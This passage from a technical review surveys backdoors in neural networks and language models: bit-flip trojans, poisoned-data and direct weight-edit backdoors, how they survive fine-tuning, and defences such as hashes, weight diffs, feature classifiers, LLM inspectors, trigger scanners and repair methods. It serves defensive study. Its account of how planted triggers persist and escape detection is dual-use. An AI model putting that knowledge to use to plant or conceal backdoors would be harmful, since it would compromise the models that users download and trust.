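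An attacker who shares a machine with a model can sometimes flip bits in its stored weights by disturbing the memory hardware. If a weight is an eight-bit whole number between −128 and 127, flipping its last bit changes it by 1 and flipping its first bit changes it by 128. Rakin, He and Fan showed in 2020 that flipping a small set of chosen bits could add a backdoor to an image classifier, and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reported that one bit can be enough.

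Zhang and colleagues failed to produce a backdoor in ResNet-18 when they changed only one weight. But they had fixed the trigger in advance, whereas the bit-flip attacks also fitted the trigger to the network. The smallest number of changes that can add a backdoor therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose the trigger.

### Whether an edit survives later training

People who download a pre-trained model often fine-tune it for their own task. Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a backdoor planted in a pre-trained text model could survive this fine-tuning. If the user's texts never contain the trigger "cf", its vector receives no gradient during fine-tuning. More generally, if an edit has no effect on clean inputs, later training on such inputs does not directly work to undo it, so the lack of side effects that surgery aims for can also make a backdoor last.

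Fine-tuning can still break an edit without changing the edited matrix. The model's answer also depends on the key that arrives from earlier layers and on how later layers use the value, and training can change either.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measured this decay in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the share of successful edits on the ZsRE questions for models with 1,000 edited facts, before and after fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning tasks. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

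| Model | Editing method | After the edit | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Over all the ZsRE runs on these models, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by an average of 38% of its earlier value, and LoRA and a similar method reduced it by 29% to 30%. The reduction from full fine-tuning varied widely between models. It was about 5% in GPT-J, 35% in GPT-2 XL and 74% in Llama-2. Some of the published figures look like copying errors. For example, the MEMIT results for 1,000 edits to Llama-2 are identical on two data sets.

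AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without a penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because a matrix's gradient is built from the keys in the training text and is zero in directions those keys never use. More likely, fine-tuning changes the keys themselves, which would also fit their finding that tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than tuning all the layers.

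In a smaller study, *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited facts in an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th of its 48. The edited facts survived as well as facts the model had learned in pre-training. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding, because Wen and Zhang froze the edited matrix and every layer before it, so the keys couldn't change. Cheng and colleagues also trained layers before the edited ones, which can change the keys.

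When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned the whole model, edited facts were usually more fragile than the model's own. About 80% of the facts that the model had known with confidence survived the edit, and fine-tuning barely reduced that share. The loss of edited facts depended on the editing method and the training data. ROME's edits survived best when the new training data had the same sentence format as the edits and worst in the other tasks.

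Backdoors from poisoned data can last longer. In the experiments with 20 triggered examples, the researchers trained the backdoored models again on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful compliance with the trigger, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 84% | 86% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 96% | 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 64% | 72% |
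| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 56% | 6% |

The test had only 50 harmful requests, so each one counts for two percentage points and the small increases may be due to chance. The backdoor clearly survived in four models and nearly disappeared in the fifth. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama without instruction tuning, the extra training also eliminated ordinary refusals, raising compliance without the trigger from 10% to 100%.

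None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning removes a triggered response added by a direct edit. The results for edited facts suggest that such a backdoor might decay, but the gradient argument suggests that it might not if clean text seldom activates it, so an owner can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

### File hashes and comparison with a base model

A file hash is a short string computed from every bit of a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so users who know the hash of the original can tell whether their copy is identical. They do not need to know what a backdoor looks like, and the check detects an edit of three weights as reliably as an edit of three billion.

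The hash has to come from a trustworthy source, though. Somebody who checked the altered GPT-J against a hash from the misspelled "EleuterAI" account could have confirmed only that the download matched the altered file. A matching hash also doesn't show that the original was clean, since the original may have been trained on poisoned data.

Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records a model's origin, its relation to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. The signature shows who vouches for the model and whether anybody has changed it since signing. They also advise repeating integrity checks after delivery. For bit flips, this means checking the weights in memory, because the file on disk hasn't changed.

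Many legitimate models have no published hash because somebody has fine-tuned them or rounded their weights to save space. If the supplier declares which base model it started from, an inspector can subtract the base model's weights from the supplied model's. Fine-tuning and rounding usually change weights throughout the model, while a dormant-unit edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot. Each unit has three vectors, so an edit to seven units changes 21 vectors and leaves every other weight identical to the base.

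Such a comparison finds a change without revealing its purpose, so the weight edit that stopped a small Qwen model from repeating itself would also stand out. Disclosure helps because an inspector can compare the changes found with those declared. The comparison is much less informative about poisoned fine-tuning, which changes nearly all the weights, just as legitimate fine-tuning does.

### Unusual weights

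If the base model is unavailable, the inspector has to judge the weights without a comparison. Zeng and colleagues tested two ways to do this on 114 models with dormant-unit edits and 103 unedited public models. In the first, a language model received the complete weights of one of these models and had up to two hours to inspect them and run that model. It wasn't told the trigger, the planted response or where an edit might be.

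GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model as edited. It reached no decision on the remaining edited models or the other 102 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 edited models and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It correctly judged 96 clean models to be unedited, but wrongly judged 47 edited models to be unedited too.

The second approach turned such inspections into a fixed test that needs fewer resources to repeat. The test computes five features for each model from the units in its last feed-forward layer. Two came from studying how the language models had recognised edits, and measure whether a unit's weight vectors are unusually long or short compared with those of other units. The other three came from the construction of the edit. One of these measures how closely a unit's output points towards a single token.

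The researchers fitted a simple classifier to these features on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66:

| Features | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two from language models' inspections | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from the construction of the edit | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector therefore found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, without using a clean reference model. All the edited models were versions of three base models with two kinds of trigger, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets. This made the test fairly easy in one respect, because the classifier had almost certainly trained on models very similar to every edited model in the test. How well it would work on a different base model, or on a different kind of edit such as a rank-one update, is unknown.

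Text classifiers can be inspected in a similar way through their word vectors. A rare word such as "cf" normally has little to do with the sentiment of a film review, so it is suspicious if its vector resembles those for "great" and "amazing". Kurita and colleagues proposed a behavioural test that inserts each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and counts how often the label changes. A rare word that changes almost every label is suspicious. With 30,000 words and 100 texts, the test takes three million runs of the classifier, which is feasible for a small model. Testing all pairs of words would take 15,000 times as many runs.

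### False alarms when edits are rare

About half of the models in the detection experiment had edits. On a public site for sharing models, the share is presumably much lower. If it is 1 in 1,000 and the combined detector has the same error rates as in the test, then among 100,000 models the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited ones and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1 in 107 flagged models would have edits.

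| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | True cases among flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-feature detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1 in 107 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 1 in 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1 in 14 |

Even the order of the last column is uncertain, because the tests included so few clean models. Three false alarms in 31 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 2% to 26%. The detector's figure could therefore be from about 1 in 23 to 1 in 280. Astra's single false alarm in 103 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

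A flag from the five-feature detector is thus a reason to examine a model more closely, but it is far too weak to justify accusing a supplier. If a site sent every flagged model to Astra, and the two methods made unrelated errors, about two in five of the models flagged twice would actually have been edited. However, the two steps together would miss a third of the edits, and the errors are probably related because both methods examine the same weights. The site could also raise the detector's threshold. The published detector classes a model as edited when the estimated probability of an edit exceeds 0.5, but that estimate is based on a collection in which edits were common.

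Under the same assumptions, a negative result lowers the chance that a model has been edited from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. This applies only to the kind of edit that the detector is designed to find.

### Searching for the trigger through behaviour

Ordinary behavioural tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger. It is more direct to search for an input that causes a suspicious response. For an image classifier with ten labels, a program can look for a small pattern that makes the classifier give every picture the same label. Language models can write an unlimited number of responses, and their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so an exhaustive search for a trigger of several tokens is impractical.

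In February 2026, Microsoft published research on a scanner that gets the model to supply the candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that models with backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The continuations often include poisoned examples, with the trigger.
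2. Find strings that recur in these texts.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measure its effect on the model. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual reply becomes improbable.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them causes a large change in the replies.

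The search doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because in some models part of it was enough to cause the planted response. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This also makes the backdoor easier to set off by accident.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In most of the failures on fixed sentences, the second step missed the trigger or the third ranked it too low. The scanner needs the weight files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. Microsoft reports that the scanner works best when the planted response is fixed and may miss other types of backdoor.

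Searching for memorised training data may not reveal edits made without training. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning on poisoned examples. When the weights are set directly, by a formula or an analyst, the model is not trained on such examples, so the first step may have nothing to extract. The later steps might still recognise a trigger supplied as a candidate, but nobody has tested the scanner on direct edits. A clean result is evidence about poisoned fine-tuning, so checking for direct edits requires a separate inspection of the weights.

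### Removing a backdoor

An owner who no longer has the original weights has to repair the model, and a repair can have side effects of its own.

In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) start from a report of one failure, which contains a prompt and the unsafe reply it produced. They calculate how strongly the probability of that reply depends on each token of the prompt and treat the most influential group of tokens as the likely trigger. Then they train the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those tokens. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the old ones, much as logit anchoring does. The repair uses 300 clean examples in addition to the report.

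They tested the method on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, using five attacks and four ordinary tasks. In Llama-3.1 8B, the attacks' success rates fell from 91–99% to 0–5%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by one to five percentage points. Repairing the same models with standard fine-tuning left success rates of 78–99%, and using ROME left 91–97%. Half of the data used to plant these backdoors was poisoned, so they may have been harder to remove than most.

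Gao and colleagues don't report an instance-wise measure. On film reviews, for example, one repaired model's accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, but as many as 12% of its answers could have changed.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need a reported failure. They train the suspect model on extra, harmless data and then make it unlearn that data, which they found also removes existing backdoors. In the better of their two versions, unlearning reverses the direction of the model's internal vectors for the extra data, while continued training on clean examples preserves its normal answers. The table includes perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (e raised to the power of the average loss per token), on a collection of simple stories.

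| Model | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.60% | 0.98% | 98.32% | 98.58% | 5.73 | 6.39 |
| Llama | 93.27% | 0.83% | 95.49% | 97.04% | 5.83 | 7.28 |
| Qwen | 98.53% | 0.73% | 91.32% | 90.19% | 5.50 | 6.13 |

Clean accuracy rose in two models and fell by about one point in the third, but perplexity on the stories rose by 11% in Mistral and Qwen and by 25% in Llama. The repair trained the models on clean question-and-answer data but not on the stories, so nothing protected their old behaviour there. The other version of the method, which uses a cruder kind of unlearning, increased perplexity by 67% to 95%.

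Rachapudi and colleagues detect a backdoor by comparing the suspect model with a clean one, although they describe their approach as needing no clean reference model. The removal step does work without one. For two of the three models, the paper gives a size of about 1 billion parameters in the text but 7 or 8 billion in the results.

Both teams tested only backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning, so their success rates may not hold for direct edits. For edits to dormant units, Zeng and colleagues point to an older repair that removes units inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. They haven't shown that it would eliminate the planted response, but it might at least do little harm, since the network's outputs on ordinary inputs hardly depend on dormant units.
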